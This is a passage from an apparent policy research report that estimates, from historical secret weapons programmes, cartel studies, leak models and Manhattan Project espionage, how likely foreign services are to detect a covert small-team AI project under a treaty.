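Eight confirmations meet the definition, because a foreign service or inspectorate reached the conclusion while the programme was still secret or, in Iraq's case, while the government was still trying to hide it. They took 6, 5, 9, 15, 8, 2, 6 and 3 years, which makes 54. Three cases contribute only years. South Africa ran its programme for 16 years before it began dismantling the bombs, North Korea hid its enrichment work for 14 years before displaying it, and Aum had 5 years before its attack. The total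 is 89 programme-years:

h = 8 ÷ 89 = 0.09, or about 9% a year

With only eight detections, chance alone could have made the count five or twelve. The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% interval based on the Poisson distribution, which describes how often independent events occur in a given period. Here the interval runs from about 4% to 18% a year. If the true hazard were 3.9%, 89 programme-years would produce eight or more detections only 2.5% of the time, and a hazard of 17.7% would produce eight or fewer just as rarely.

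The covert state project in the template starts four years before the deadline. Over that time, an annual hazard of 9% gives a 30% chance of detection, and the ends of the interval give 14% and 51%.

We can roughly check the constant hazard against ten of the programmes, excluding Aum's, which lasted only five years. Foreign services confirmed three of the ten (30%) within five years and seven (70%) within ten years, while the formula predicts 36% and 59%. The match is tolerable. The small differences would fit a hazard that rises as a programme grows, but ten cases are too few to establish that.

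The interval of 4% to 18% covers only sampling error, and it depends on the cases being independent, which they are not. Iran, Libya and North Korea all bought from Khan's network, so one successful operation against the network could expose several customers. The discovery of Natanz also gave services a reason to watch Iran more closely before work on Fordow began. The uncertainty is therefore wider than the interval, and doubt about which programmes belong in the table widens it further.

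### How the rate changes with the reference class

Recounting the same cases under different rules gives these results:

| Reference class or rule | Detections | Programme-years | Hazard per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eleven cases, confirmation by outsiders | 8 | 89 | 9% | 4–18% |
| Any exposure counts, whoever caused it | 11 | 92 | 12% | 6–21% |
| First correct suspicion counts | 10 | 43 | 23% | 11–43% |
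| Nuclear programmes only | 7 | 69 | 10% | 4–21% |
| Biological and chemical programmes only | 1 | 20 | 5% | 0.1–28% |
| Programmes begun in 1990 or later | 4 | 38 | 11% | 3–27% |
| Iran's centrifuge work counted from 1985 | 8 | 104 | 8% | 3–15% |
| Aum Shinrikyo only | 0 | 5 | 0% | 0–74% |

The definition of detection affects the estimate more than most choices of cases. Counting the first correct suspicion as detection raises the hazard from 9% to 23% and the four-year probability from 30% to 61%. South Africa accounts for much of the difference, because its programme was suspected after three years but never confirmed while it ran.

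In the row for Iran, the detection lag depends on whether the analyst measures the plant or the whole programme. The construction of Natanz stayed secret for about two years, but Iran had begun working on centrifuges in about 1985, and Hansen notes that it hid sensitive nuclear activities from inspectors for nearly two decades. The programme is the better unit for an AI project because a few people with a server rack may never reach a stage that resembles the construction of Natanz. An analyst who used only the plant's short lag would therefore overestimate the chance of finding them.

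Restricting the class to recent programmes changes the rate very little. Better satellites and more digital communication should make detection easier, but targets also learn to hide their work. In 1995 American intelligence saw India preparing a nuclear test, and diplomatic pressure stopped it. Hansen recounts that in 1998 India hid its preparations at the same site much more carefully, and the tests took Washington by surprise. He also points out that the United States had been watching India less critically than Pakistan.

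Analysts may do better to choose cases by how closely services were already watching the sponsor than by date or type of weapon. Fordow was small by nuclear standards, with roughly 3,000 centrifuges that need about 32,000 square feet, according to Iran Watch. Foreign services still found it within about three years, when Iran was already a leading target. No service was targeting Aum. An analyst could reasonably use a higher hazard for a project in a heavily watched country and a lower one for a private group without a record. With so few cases, though, the size of that adjustment is a matter of judgement.

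The table is also biased because it contains only programmes that eventually became known, and regrouping them cannot fix this. Even well-studied programmes can have unknown parts. *Unknown Amad Sites, Prior to the Nuclear Archive Seizure* (Albright and Burkhard, 2021) reports that nine of the 20 main sites in Iran's Amad weapons plan were unknown to outsiders until the seizure of Iran's nuclear archive in 2018. The table also leaves out accusations about programmes that did not exist, such as the American estimate on Iraq in 2002.

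### Do nuclear cases apply to AI?

One objection to using these cases is that, as Scher points out, AI research leaves fewer physical traces than weapons programmes do. A bomb programme needs a reactor or an enrichment plant, and both need unusual materials, some of which escape into the air. The International Panel on Fissile Materials calculates that about 50 random air samples a day could detect plutonium extraction in an area the size of China with 90% certainty. A hundred AI chips give off nothing that would let anyone search an area that large.

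Baker's comparison of nuclear and AI treaties avoids the problem because it covers only AI development that relies on thousands of specialised chips. Data centres of that size, unlike a server rack in an office, somewhat resemble enrichment plants.

We can test the objection against the table by asking whether the kind of evidence behind each confirmation could have reached a service from a project of thirty people and a rack of computers. In five of the eight cases, it probably could not have. Debris from an explosion confirmed the Soviet bomb. Construction work revealed Dimona and Natanz, and a tunnel in a mountainside helped to reveal Fordow. Libya's secret came out through suppliers of specialised centrifuge parts, and a project that could buy ordinary chips in small numbers would not need such suppliers.

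The Iraqi and Syrian cases partly apply to a small AI project. The Iraqi defector could just as well have described a computer project, but inspectors could check his story only because Iraq had lost a war and had to let them in. The decisive evidence on Syria was photographs reportedly copied from a Syrian official's computer. A service could steal an AI project's files in the same way, but it would first have to know whose computer to search. In Syria, an odd building on satellite images had already attracted attention.

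Biopreparat fully passes the test. Its buildings were visible from space, but analysts learned little from them because they had a legitimate use, and it was a person who revealed the secret. The National Academies chapter similarly describes satellites as unlikely to find hidden stocks of weapons and human sources as the surest way to find them, noting that even Iraq and North Korea had high-level defectors. Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project, whom *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* describes as mostly ideological, are another example. Intercepted messages can also reveal a project without relying on physical traces. The National Security Archive reports that American intelligence first detected Arzamas-16, the secret Soviet city where scientists designed the bomb, through communications.

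The objection applies only to successful detections. South Africa, North Korea and Aum all left physical traces, but foreign services failed to confirm their programmes. Services could presumably also miss an AI project that leaves fewer traces, so these three cases keep their full weight in a base rate for AI.

The new hazard rate is the number of detections that did not depend on physical traces, divided by the same 89 programme-years. Other detections only end the period in which a defector might have come forward. Counting Biopreparat alone gives 1 ÷ 89, or 1.1% a year, with a 95% interval from almost zero to 6%. Adding Iraq and Syria gives 3 ÷ 89, or 3.4% a year, with an interval from 0.7% to 10%. For the four-year state project, the probability of detection falls from 30% to between 4% and 13%.

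The calculation treats the channels as independent, which is doubtful. Services often recruit sources because a satellite image has shown them where to look, and without that help the chance of detection through human sources might be lower than 1% to 3% a year. An AI project also leaves digital traces that most of these programmes did not, such as its staff's online activity and use of commercial software. These traces raise the chance of detection, but no past case shows by how much. The rate also comes mostly from programmes with thousands of staff. Pasechnik was one of more than 30,000 people who could have exposed Biopreparat, while a thirty-person project has about a thousandth as many potential sources.

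## Correcting for programmes that were never found

The hazard rate of 9% a year comes from eleven programmes that outsiders now know about. If a government ran another programme for ten years and then closed it without any outsider ever hearing of it, those ten years are missing from the 89 programme-years in the calculation. Foreign services failed to detect the programme in all ten, so leaving them out makes detection look easier than it was. This selection bias arises because a programme usually gets onto the list by being detected, which is the event the analyst wants to measure.

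### Five programmes found and five missed

Suppose governments start ten secret programmes at the same time. Foreign services find five of them, after 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 years. The other five run for ten years undetected. A historian who knows only about the first five counts 5 detections in 20 programme-years, a hazard of 0.25 a year. Someone who knew about all ten would count the same 5 detections in 70 programme-years, a hazard of 0.07. The historian would give a new programme a 71% chance of detection within five years, but the chance based on all ten is only 30%.

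The five hidden programmes are censored cases, meaning that nobody had detected them when observation stopped, so the analyst knows only that their detection lags are longer than ten years. Dropping them produces the historian's error. Treating them as found in year ten is also wrong, because it adds five detections that never happened and raises the five-year probability to 51%. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients outlive a trial, counts the years a censored case was observed but doesn't count it as a detection. The 9% estimate already treats South Africa, North Korea and Aum Shinrikyo this way.

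The Kaplan-Meier method, a standard tool of survival analysis, doesn't require a constant hazard. For each detection, it calculates the share of the programmes under observation that stayed hidden. In the example, nine of ten survive the first detection, then eight of nine, seven of eight and six of seven. Multiplying these shares gives a 60% chance of staying hidden for five years, and so a 40% chance of detection. If one of the hidden programmes had started six and a half years after the others, observation would have stopped when it was three and a half years old. It would count as under observation only for the first two detections, and the last two shares would become six of seven and five of six. The chance of detection within five years would then be 43%.

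All five detections in the example came in the first six years. That could be luck, or it could mean that some programmes are much easier to find than others. In the second case, a programme that has stayed hidden for six years is probably hard to find, and its hazard from then on is lower than a new programme's.

Survival analysis can't account for programmes that nobody has heard of. Researchers running a medical trial know how many patients entered it, but intelligence historians have no complete list of secret programmes.

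### Why the known cases can't supply the missing number

Economists have the same problem with cartels, groups of firms that secretly agree to fix prices. Several studies used the lifetimes of discovered cartels to estimate that authorities catch about 15% of active cartels each year. Harrington and Wei (2017), in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us About the Duration of All Cartels?*, show that the 15% is actually the yearly chance that a cartel ends, whether authorities catch it or it collapses by itself. Discovered cartels would have the same lifetimes if authorities caught 15% a year and none collapsed, or if authorities caught 1% and about 14% collapsed. In the first case every cartel is eventually discovered, while in the second about 93% never are.

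The weapons programmes happen to give the same rate of 15% a year, since foreign services took a combined 54 years to confirm eight of them (8 ÷ 54). By Harrington and Wei's reasoning, that rate combines detection with everything else that can end a secret programme, such as a new leader or a lack of money. It is therefore an upper limit on the hazard of detection, and we can't tell from the lags alone whether services found nearly every programme or hardly any.

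This argument assumes that all cartels have the same chances of discovery and collapse. When the chances of discovery differ, easily discovered cartels are overrepresented among the known ones, and they tend to have short lives. Differences in stability have the opposite effect, because fragile cartels often collapse before anyone notices them. In most of Harrington and Wei's simulations, the average lifetime of discovered cartels was within 20% of the true average. This gives some support to lifetime estimates based on discovered cartels, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty about how many cartels were never discovered.

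Some secret weapons programmes are easier to find than others. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, argues that others are more likely to detect a weapons programme if it runs alongside a civil nuclear energy programme. A list of known programmes may therefore over-represent countries with a civil nuclear industry.

Analysts don't know how many programmes were never found, but they can still test how much those programmes would change the detection rate. Another 89 undetected programme-years, or about nine unknown programmes that each ran for ten years, would halve the 9% rate. The table below gives the four-year chance of detection for the covert state project under three assumptions. The last two columns count only detections that didn't depend on physical traces such as reactors or fallout.

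| Unknown programmes, ten years each | All eight detections | Biopreparat, Iraq and Syria | Biopreparat only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 13% | 4% |
| Five | 21% | 8% | 3% |
| Eleven | 15% | 6% | 2% |

Eleven unknown nuclear programmes of that length are implausible, because they would have needed conspicuous plants. Unknown biological and chemical programmes are more plausible, because their equipment is smaller and has ordinary uses. Uncertainty about which past detections carry over to AI (the columns) affects the estimate more than uncertainty about the number of unknown programmes (the rows), at least up to eleven.

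### Audits: comparing what services knew with what existed

Outsiders occasionally obtain the records of a secret programme, which lets analysts check how much of it outsiders had already found. Iran's Amad weapons plan is the best example, because Israel seized part of Iran's nuclear archive in early 2018. Of the plan's 20 main sites, Albright and Burkhard count nine that outsiders had missed entirely and three that Western intelligence and the IAEA partly knew about but hadn't located. The agencies knew the location of another seven and some of what went on there. The location of the last site is still unknown, and the archive doesn't describe its activities.

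The share of sites detected depends on the definition:

| What counts as detecting a site | Sites | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing its location and some of its activities | 7 of 20 | 35% |
| Knowing at least partly that it existed | 10 of 20 | 50% |
| The same, plus Al Ghadir, which services found under another name | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| The same, plus Shahid Boroujerdi, which was visible in satellite images | 12 of 20 | 60% |

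The first definition is closest to the template's. The last one counts a satellite image as detection even if nobody understood what it showed. Albright, Heinonen and colleagues write that Israeli officials did not connect the Shahid Boroujerdi tunnel complex with Amad until they read the archive.

Al Ghadir is harder to classify. It was the Amad-era name of the Fordow enrichment plant (Institute for Science and International Security, 2020), which Western governments exposed in 2009. Albright and Burkhard still count it as missed, because nobody knew that Amad had started it to make weapons-grade uranium. It is a success if services only had to find a secret nuclear site, but a failure if they had to find this part of the weapons plan.

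The case also shows that the historical table dates the start of Fordow too late, at 2006. Iran halted the Amad plan in 2003, so the project must have started at least three years earlier, which makes its lag at least six years instead of three. Harrington and Wei expect the same error with cartels, since investigators can date a conspiracy only from the earliest evidence they have. Correcting Fordow alone barely changes the hazard (8 ÷ 92 is still about 9%), but correcting similar errors in other cases would lower it further.

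The share of sites detected is also different from the share of programmes detected. Foreign governments knew long before 2018 that Iran had worked on nuclear weapons, even though they missed about half of the sites. A programme with twenty sites gives an intelligence service twenty chances to notice it, whereas a low-infrastructure AI project may have only one site. In that respect a single Amad site is the better comparison, although many Amad sites contained specialised equipment that an AI project wouldn't need.

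An analyst can turn the shares into a very rough annual chance that a site is found. About 15 years passed between the end of Amad and the seizure of the archive in 2018. Finding 35% of the sites in that time implies 3% a year, and finding 50% implies 5%. But work at many of the sites stopped long before the seizure, which left less for services to notice.

The twenty sites are not twenty independent tests. The same Iranian officials arranged their secrecy, the same foreign services searched for them, and one defector or stolen document could have revealed several at once. If the outcomes were independent, 7 out of 20 would give a 95% interval of 15% to 59%. Survey statisticians allow for related cases with the formula

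effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of cases and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of any two. With a correlation of 0.3, which is only an illustration, the 20 sites carry as much information as three independent ones. Even perfect knowledge of Amad would be one country's experience, and it couldn't show how services perform elsewhere.

The audit may be incomplete too, because Israel took only a portion of the archive, and Albright and Burkhard describe their 20 sites as the bulk of the facilities. Any sites that nobody has found would make the true shares lower. On the other hand, agencies don't publish everything they know, and one may have secretly known about a site counted as missed.

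Iraq provides a second audit with a worse result. According to the Federation of American Scientists' guide to Iraq's nuclear programme, the American target list contained two nuclear targets on 16 January 1991, just before the air campaign began. Inspectors later uncovered more than twenty sites and described sixteen as main facilities. Even if both targets were main facilities, the list covered only 2 of 16, or 13%. A target list may omit sites that intelligence agencies know about, so this is an imperfect measure of detection. Still, the difference between 13% in Iraq and 35% or more in Iran suggests that neither figure is reliable as a general rate.

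The countries audited this way also aren't a random sample. Iraq had lost a war, and Israel went to great lengths to get Iran's archive because it already regarded the programme as a threat. Services may do worse in countries they watch less closely. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), which models secret nuclear programmes, assumes much better detection. It sets its detection formula to match the IAEA's 90% target for diverted material and infers that inspectors would miss only about 10% of undeclared enrichment, an assumption that neither audit supports.

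### An audit that doesn't need complete records

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates the undetected share of corporate frauds without a full list of them. After the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed following the Enron scandal of 2001, new auditors, journalists and investors examined its former clients, about a fifth of large American public companies, with unusual care. The paper compares how often fraud came to light at these companies and at others. It includes only frauds that began before the end of November 2001, so the extra scrutiny could not have deterred them.

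Suppose, with invented figures, that fraud is discovered at 6% of former Andersen clients and 2% of other companies. If both groups cheated equally often, ordinary scrutiny finds a third of what thorough scrutiny finds, and at most a third of all fraud, because even thorough scrutiny misses some. Dyck and colleagues' best estimate is also a third, with a 95% interval of 24% to 45%. Their results ranged from 29% to 52% depending on which kind of misconduct they counted.

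The method works only if the two groups were equally dishonest beforehand, and earlier research on Andersen's clients had found no clear difference. No comparable experiment exists for secret weapons programmes, because inspectors have searched thoroughly only in countries that were already under suspicion. Under an AI treaty, inspectors could run one by searching randomly chosen laboratories much more thoroughly than usual. This would show how much routine monitoring missed, but only among laboratories that inspectors knew about and could enter.

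### Capture-recapture

Biologists often need to count animals they can't all see. They catch some, mark them, release them, and later catch a second sample. If half of the second sample carries marks, the first sample probably contained about half of the population.

Two intelligence services can take the place of the two samples. Suppose that service A finds 8 secret programmes and service B finds 6, with 4 programmes on both lists. B has found 4 of A's 8, which suggests that B finds about half of all programmes. Its 6 finds are then half of the total:

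N = 8 × 6 ÷ 4 = 12

One service knows of 8 programmes and the other knows of 6, with 4 in common, so the Petersen estimator gives a total of 8 × 6 / 4 = 12. The services know of 8 + 6 − 4 = 10 of these, which leaves an estimated 2 unseen. With numbers this small, the estimate is sensitive to the overlap. With three programmes in common, the total would be 16, with 5 unseen, and with five in common, it would be 9.6, with less than one unseen.

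Shared tips make the estimate too low. If B found two of the four programmes on both lists only because A had told it where to look, then B made only 4 finds of its own, 2 of which are also on A's list. The estimated total becomes 8 × 4 ÷ 2 = 16. The services still know of 10 programmes, so the estimated number undetected rises from 2 to 6. Allied services share information routinely, so an analyst would need to know who first detected each programme and how. If the services had instead covered different parts of the world, their lists would overlap very little and the estimate would be too high.

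Differences in how easy the programmes are to find cause a less obvious error. Suppose there are ten easy programmes, which each service finds with 80% probability, and ten difficult ones, which each finds with 10% probability. Even if the services work independently, each finds 9 programmes on average, with 6.5 in common. The formula then gives a total of about 12.5, when the true total is 20. Between them the services know of 11.5 on average, so the formula implies that they have missed one programme when they have missed eight or nine. Nearly all the missed programmes are difficult ones, and a low-infrastructure AI project would probably be difficult to find too.

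Ormosi (2011), in *A tip of the iceberg?*, applied a more advanced version of the method to European cartels. He treated the European Commission as a single searcher and each year from 1985 to 2005 as a new sample. Of the 492 firms in the data, 94 were caught more than once. From the pattern of repeat offences, he estimated that the yearly chance of catching a firm was below 20% in all but three years and often below 10%. He regards this as an upper limit for cartel firms in general, since the firms that authorities never catch are presumably no easier to catch than the others.

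His results also suggest that capture changes behaviour. A firm had a 29% chance of remaining in the catchable group through the year after a capture, compared with 88% in other years. Firms that left the group had given up, closed or perhaps learned to avoid detection, but the data can't distinguish between these possibilities.

Intelligence services have less data for these methods. Few governments have been caught running several secret programmes, which rules out Ormosi's version, and the two-list version needs records that agencies keep secret. The National Academies' *General Approaches to Capture-Recapture Sampling* describes how researchers have also used repeated arrests to estimate unauthorised border crossings. That calculation assumes that people keep trying until they succeed and have the same chance of being caught each time, which is doubtful for migrants and more so for governments.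 An alliance with good internal records could still use capture-recapture as a check. If the estimated total were well above the number of known programmes, that would be strong evidence that some had been missed, because the most likely errors make the estimate too low. For the same reason, a total close to the known number would be weak evidence that none had been missed.

### Governments start the projects they expect to hide

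Even a complete list of past programmes would be a selective sample, because leaders consider the risk of exposure before they begin. Joseph and Poznansky (2018) argue in *Media technology, covert action, and the politics of exposure* that modern communications make covert operations more likely to be exposed, which makes leaders less likely to choose them where such technology is widespread. Nuclear programmes have a similar pattern. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* concludes that since the late 1970s the threat of American sanctions has failed to stop existing programmes but has deterred vulnerable states from starting new ones.

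Suppose governments are considering ten projects, five with a detection hazard of 20% a year and five with a hazard of 5%. If all ten go ahead, services can expect to detect 43% of them within five years. If leaders can tell the two kinds apart and start only the safer projects, the figure falls to 22%, although the services are just as capable. If services got better at detecting the riskier projects, the record would not show it, because nobody starts those projects.

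Leaders are more likely to start a project if they expect to keep it secret, which is a reason to lower the estimated chance of detecting a real project. But the leaders behind past weapons programmes presumably also hoped to keep them secret, so a hazard rate based on those programmes already includes some of this selection. An analyst who made a full deduction for it would be counting it twice. The selection is also weaker when leaders misjudge the risk of detection, as the Syrian and Libyan governments seem to have done.

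A further deduction makes sense if AI gives organisers more freedom to choose a project that is hard to detect, which seems likely. A government that wants a bomb has to produce plutonium or enriched uranium somewhere, whereas one that wants advanced AI might choose between a large data centre and a small research team. If a treaty makes large data centres easy to find, the small team becomes more attractive to a government that believes little compute could be enough. The projects that go ahead would then be harder to detect than the average project governments had considered.

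Strategic selection also makes it hard to judge whether a treaty is working. Harrington and Chang (2009), in *Birth and Death of Cartels*, point out that a policy can change both how many cartels form and how many the authorities discover. If services found fewer secret AI projects after a treaty came into force, governments might have started fewer or hidden them better. Random audits could help distinguish between these explanations, because they also find projects that ordinary monitoring has missed.

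## Scaling the estimate for staff and duration

Most past weapons programmes of known size had far more staff than a low-infrastructure AI project, so an analyst who uses their hazard rate has to decide how far to lower it. The simplest method is to assign each person a small yearly chance of exposing the secret and add those chances together. But estimates of the chance per person differ by a factor of hundreds, and the total risk may not shrink in proportion to the staff.

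### Grimes's model of leaks

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, built a model of this kind to test whether popular conspiracy theories could be true. Everyone who knows the secret has the same chance p per year of exposing it, by accident or on purpose, and one leak is enough. If N people know, the yearly rate of exposure is

φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

and the chance of exposure within t years is

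L = 1 − exp(−φ × t)

This is the constant-hazard formula with φ in place of h. To estimate p, Grimes used three American scandals that insiders exposed and assumed each had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did.

| Scandal | Staff | Years to exposure | p, per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the National Security Agency's mass surveillance of internet users | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
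| The Tuskegee study, which withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| Unsound forensic science at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

For PRISM, a 50% chance over six years requires a φ of ln 2 ÷ 6, or 0.116 a year, and 30,000 people produce that rate if p is 4.09 in a million. Grimes used this value, his lowest, for his main results to be as generous as possible to the conspirators. Even so, if the 411,000 people who worked for NASA in 1965 had all known that the moon landings were fake, the secret would have had a 95% chance of coming out within 3.7 years.

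In the model, small groups have a low risk of exposure. The risk is 5% for about 2,500 people keeping a secret for five years, or for 125 people keeping one for a century. For a thirty-person AI project, the chance of exposure within five years is 0.06% at the lowest leak rate and 3.6% at the highest.

The formula has a mathematical flaw that affects estimates for large groups. φ is a probability, so it can't exceed 1, but the second equation treats it as a rate, which has no such limit. As a result, the model never gives more than a 63% chance of exposure within a year, however many people know. The answer also depends on the unit of time. If we measure in months and divide p by twelve, the NASA secret reaches a 95% chance of exposure after 1.9 years instead of 3.7. Replacing φ with N × p removes the problem, and for thirty people the two values are practically identical.

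Grimes made a second mistake, which he later corrected. His original equation allowed the total chance of exposure to fall as conspirators died. In one example it peaked at 38% after 29 years and then declined, which is impossible, because a secret that is out stays out. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced φ × t with the sum of φ over time, written as an integral:

L = 1 − exp(−∫φ(t) dt)

The results for a constant staff did not change. Richard Tol pointed out in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) that survival models with changing probabilities had existed since 1972. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* uses the corrected equation but keeps the limit on φ.

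For a small project, the corrected version amounts to counting person-years, where one person-year means one person knowing the secret for one year. A project with ten people for two years and then fifty for three years has 170 person-years. At the FBI scandal's leak rate, that gives a 4% chance of exposure.

### What the three scandals measure

The philosopher Kurtis Hagen wrote the most detailed critique of the model, *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022). He objects that all three cases are secrets that came out, so they can't show how many secrets are kept. This selection bias, which also affects the list of weapons programmes, makes p too high. Grimes accepts that it might, but thinks his other assumptions more than offset it.

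The most important of those assumptions concerns headcount. Grimes counted the entire staff of the National Security Agency, although he believes that far fewer of them knew about PRISM. Overstating N makes p too low. In the FBI case, 28 analysts did the microscopic hair comparisons at the centre of the scandal, but Grimes used the whole forensic staff of 500 because the whistleblower, Frederic Whitehurst, had exposed problems across the department. The case implies a 3.6% chance that a thirty-person project is exposed within five years if N is 500, and a 46% chance if N is 28.

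The relevant headcount is everyone in a position to find out about the wrongdoing, which is larger than the inner group and usually smaller than the institution. Hagen cites the philosopher M Dentith, who notes that none of the three whistleblowers had taken part in the wrongdoing. Whitehurst, for example, worked in the laboratory and found out about it. In a project of thirty people who share an office, the number is probably all thirty, plus some outsiders.

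Hagen also disputes that one leak is enough. Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, reported in 2006 that the company was giving the National Security Agency access to vast amounts of data. Two agency employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also tried to raise the alarm, but little changed until Edward Snowden produced documents in 2013. Peter Buxtun tried repeatedly to expose the Tuskegee study before he succeeded in 1972. Grimes's p is therefore closer to a rate of successful exposures than to a rate of leaks. An intelligence service might take an unproven tip more seriously than a newspaper would, but it would still need corroboration to reach 90% confidence.

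These cases also involved employees in a democracy who told the public about conduct they thought was wrong, whereas staff on a secret state AI project may be proud of it and may face prison or worse for talking. Above all, Grimes deliberately left out exposure by outsiders, and his cases include nobody who secretly worked for a foreign government. Recruited agents are one of the main ways a foreign service would learn of such a project, so an analyst needs a separate rate for them.

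### Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project

The American atomic bomb project of the Second World War offers one, because historians have identified many of the Soviet Union's sources inside it. Klehr and Haynes (2019), in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, count four at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb: Klaus Fuchs, David Greenglass, Theodore Hall and Oscar Seborer. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* also names Russell McNutt, who supplied designs of the Oak Ridge uranium plant, and George Koval, and mentions an unidentified source on plutonium. Clarence Hiskey, a chemist at Columbia University, brings the total to eight. This count excludes Alan Nunn May, who passed on information about a Canadian reactor.

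According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, the project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak. If it had employed that many for three years, eight spies would be about 21 spies per million people per year, five times Grimes's lowest leak rate.

However, the peak workforce overstates the average. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, used a once-secret personnel report to estimate that about 485,000 people worked on the project up to August 1945 and that it replaced about 17% of its workers each month. If around 100,000 were still employed at the end, the other 385,000 hires were replacements, which at that rate implies about 190,000 person-years of work. The rate of spies then doubles to 42 per million person-years, and a thirty-person project would have a 0.6% chance of containing a spy within five years.

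Most of those 485,000 people built or ran factories. A thirty-person AI team would be more like the staff of Los Alamos, who knew what they were making. Wellerstein puts the laboratory and its related sites at a couple of thousand people at most. Four spies among 2,000 people in about two and a half years is a rate of 800 spies per million people per year, nearly twenty times the rate for the whole project. At that rate, a team of thirty would have an 11% chance of at least one spy within five years.

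Counting every leak gives a much higher figure. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* quotes the project's official history, which records over 1,500 leaks of secret information to unauthorised people and about 100 suspected cases of espionage. Spread over 190,000 person-years, the leaks come to about 0.8% per person per year. Most were careless talk, and a foreign service would have learned nothing from them. Investigators traced Southern clergymen's sermons about the energy in uranium-235 to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

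| Basis for the rate | Per million people per year | Chance within five years for 30 people |
|---|---|---|
| Grimes's lowest rate (PRISM) | 4 | 0.06% |
| Manhattan Project spies, all staff | 42 | 0.6% |
| Grimes's highest rate (FBI forensics) | 245 | 3.6% |
| Spies at Los Alamos only | 800 | 11% |
| Manhattan Project leaks of any kind | 7,900 | 69% |

The last row measures something close to collection, the stage at which some evidence gets out. The rows for spies come closer to measuring detection, but they could be too high or too low. Historians may not have found every spy. Until 1995 the public knew of only two at Los Alamos, and Seborer's role became public in 2019. The FBI learned about him in 1955 through an informant among American communists, about nine years after he had left the laboratory. If Los Alamos had eight spies, the 11% would become 21%.

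On the other hand, the Soviet Union had unusual advantages. It was a wartime ally, and its ideology appealed to many educated people in the West. Few services today could count on so many willing helpers inside a rival's project. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* adds that the FBI and army intelligence shared the job of catching spies but were hostile to each other.

Not every spy counts as a detection, either. Moscow already knew about the bomb project when it acquired most of these sources, so it knew where to look for more. A service that has never heard of a project can't target the project's staff and depends largely on people who come forward, as Fuchs and Hall both did. Counting only those two would halve the Los Alamos rate and lower the 11% to 6%.

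### Shrinking a programme from 5,000 people to 30

All these calculations assume that the risk is proportional to the number of people. A more general assumption is that the hazard grows as staff size raised to some power α, the scaling exponent:

h = h₀ × (N ÷ N₀)^α

Here h₀ is the known hazard of a programme with N₀ staff, and h is the hazard for a project with N staff. If α is 1, halving the staff halves the hazard. If α is 0.5, the staff has to fall to a quarter of its size to halve the hazard, and if α is 0, staff size makes no difference.

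A hypothetical programme of 5,000 people has a hazard of 0.07 a year, the rate in the earlier invented example of ten programmes. Thirty people are 0.6% of 5,000.

| Scaling exponent α | Hazard per year for 30 people | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 0.75 | 0.15% | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 2.7% | 5.3% |
| 0.25 | 1.9% | 9.3% | 18% |
| 0 | 7% | 30% | 50% |

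For a very small project, the choice of exponent can matter more than all the inputs to the base rate. The five-year estimate varies by a factor of about 140 between the top and bottom rows, whereas eleven unknown programmes of ten years each would only halve the historical estimate.

Past programmes provide only weak evidence about the exponent. In the historical table, the Soviet bomb, Dimona, Biopreparat and Iraq's enrichment programme each had thousands of staff or more, and foreign services confirmed all four in a combined 35 years. South Africa, Libya and Aum Shinrikyo had much smaller programmes, and services confirmed only Libya's in a combined 29 years. If the large programmes had roughly 150 times as many staff as the small ones, the exponent would be about a quarter. One more detection among the small programmes would lower it to 0.1, while with no detections among them the data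 would set no upper limit. The large programmes also had more conspicuous buildings, which may explain part of the difference.

The Manhattan Project suggests a similarly low exponent of 0.2, since Los Alamos had about a thirtieth of the project's average staff but half of its known spies. But Los Alamos was the part of a known project that the Soviet Union most wanted to penetrate, so it is a poor model for a small project that nobody has heard of. Research on intelligence assessments doesn't settle what the exponent should be either, although Bollfrass found that services assessed larger nuclear programmes less accurately.

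An analyst who can't choose between exponents can average the resulting probabilities. Giving equal weight to exponents of 1, 0.5 and 0 produces an 11% chance of detection within five years. If the exponent of 0 gets only 10% of the weight and the other two split the rest equally, the average is 4%. In both cases, most of the average comes from the exponent of 0, which assumes that staff size doesn't affect the chance of detection. The weight on 0 therefore needs a better justification than wanting to treat the exponents equally.

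### What sets the exponent

An exponent of 1 would be correct if each person added an equal, independent risk and the project could be found only through its staff. In practice, some risks remain even when the staff is tiny.

Britain decided in 1941 to begin research on an atomic bomb, and within days an informant in the British civil service had told the Soviets, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets*. The historian John Earl Haynes says in an interview for Voices of the Manhattan Project that for a couple of years Moscow learned about the American project chiefly through Britain, because Roosevelt and Churchill had partly merged their programmes. The size of the research staff had little to do with these leaks. A government's secret AI project also needs someone to approve and fund it, and a foreign service with a source in that person's ministry may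 hear about a project with thirty researchers as easily as one with five thousand.

We can represent this by splitting the hazard into a fixed part f and a part that grows with staff:

h = f + c × N

Suppose the 5,000-person programme's annual chance of detection includes 1% from routes that don't depend on staff numbers, such as a penetrated ministry, and 6% from its staff. Each person then adds 12 in a million a year. For thirty people, the staff's contribution falls to 0.04% a year but the fixed 1% remains, so the chance of detection within five years is 5%. Scaling the whole annual chance by the ratio of staff numbers, raised to a single exponent, gives the same result if the exponent is about 0.37.

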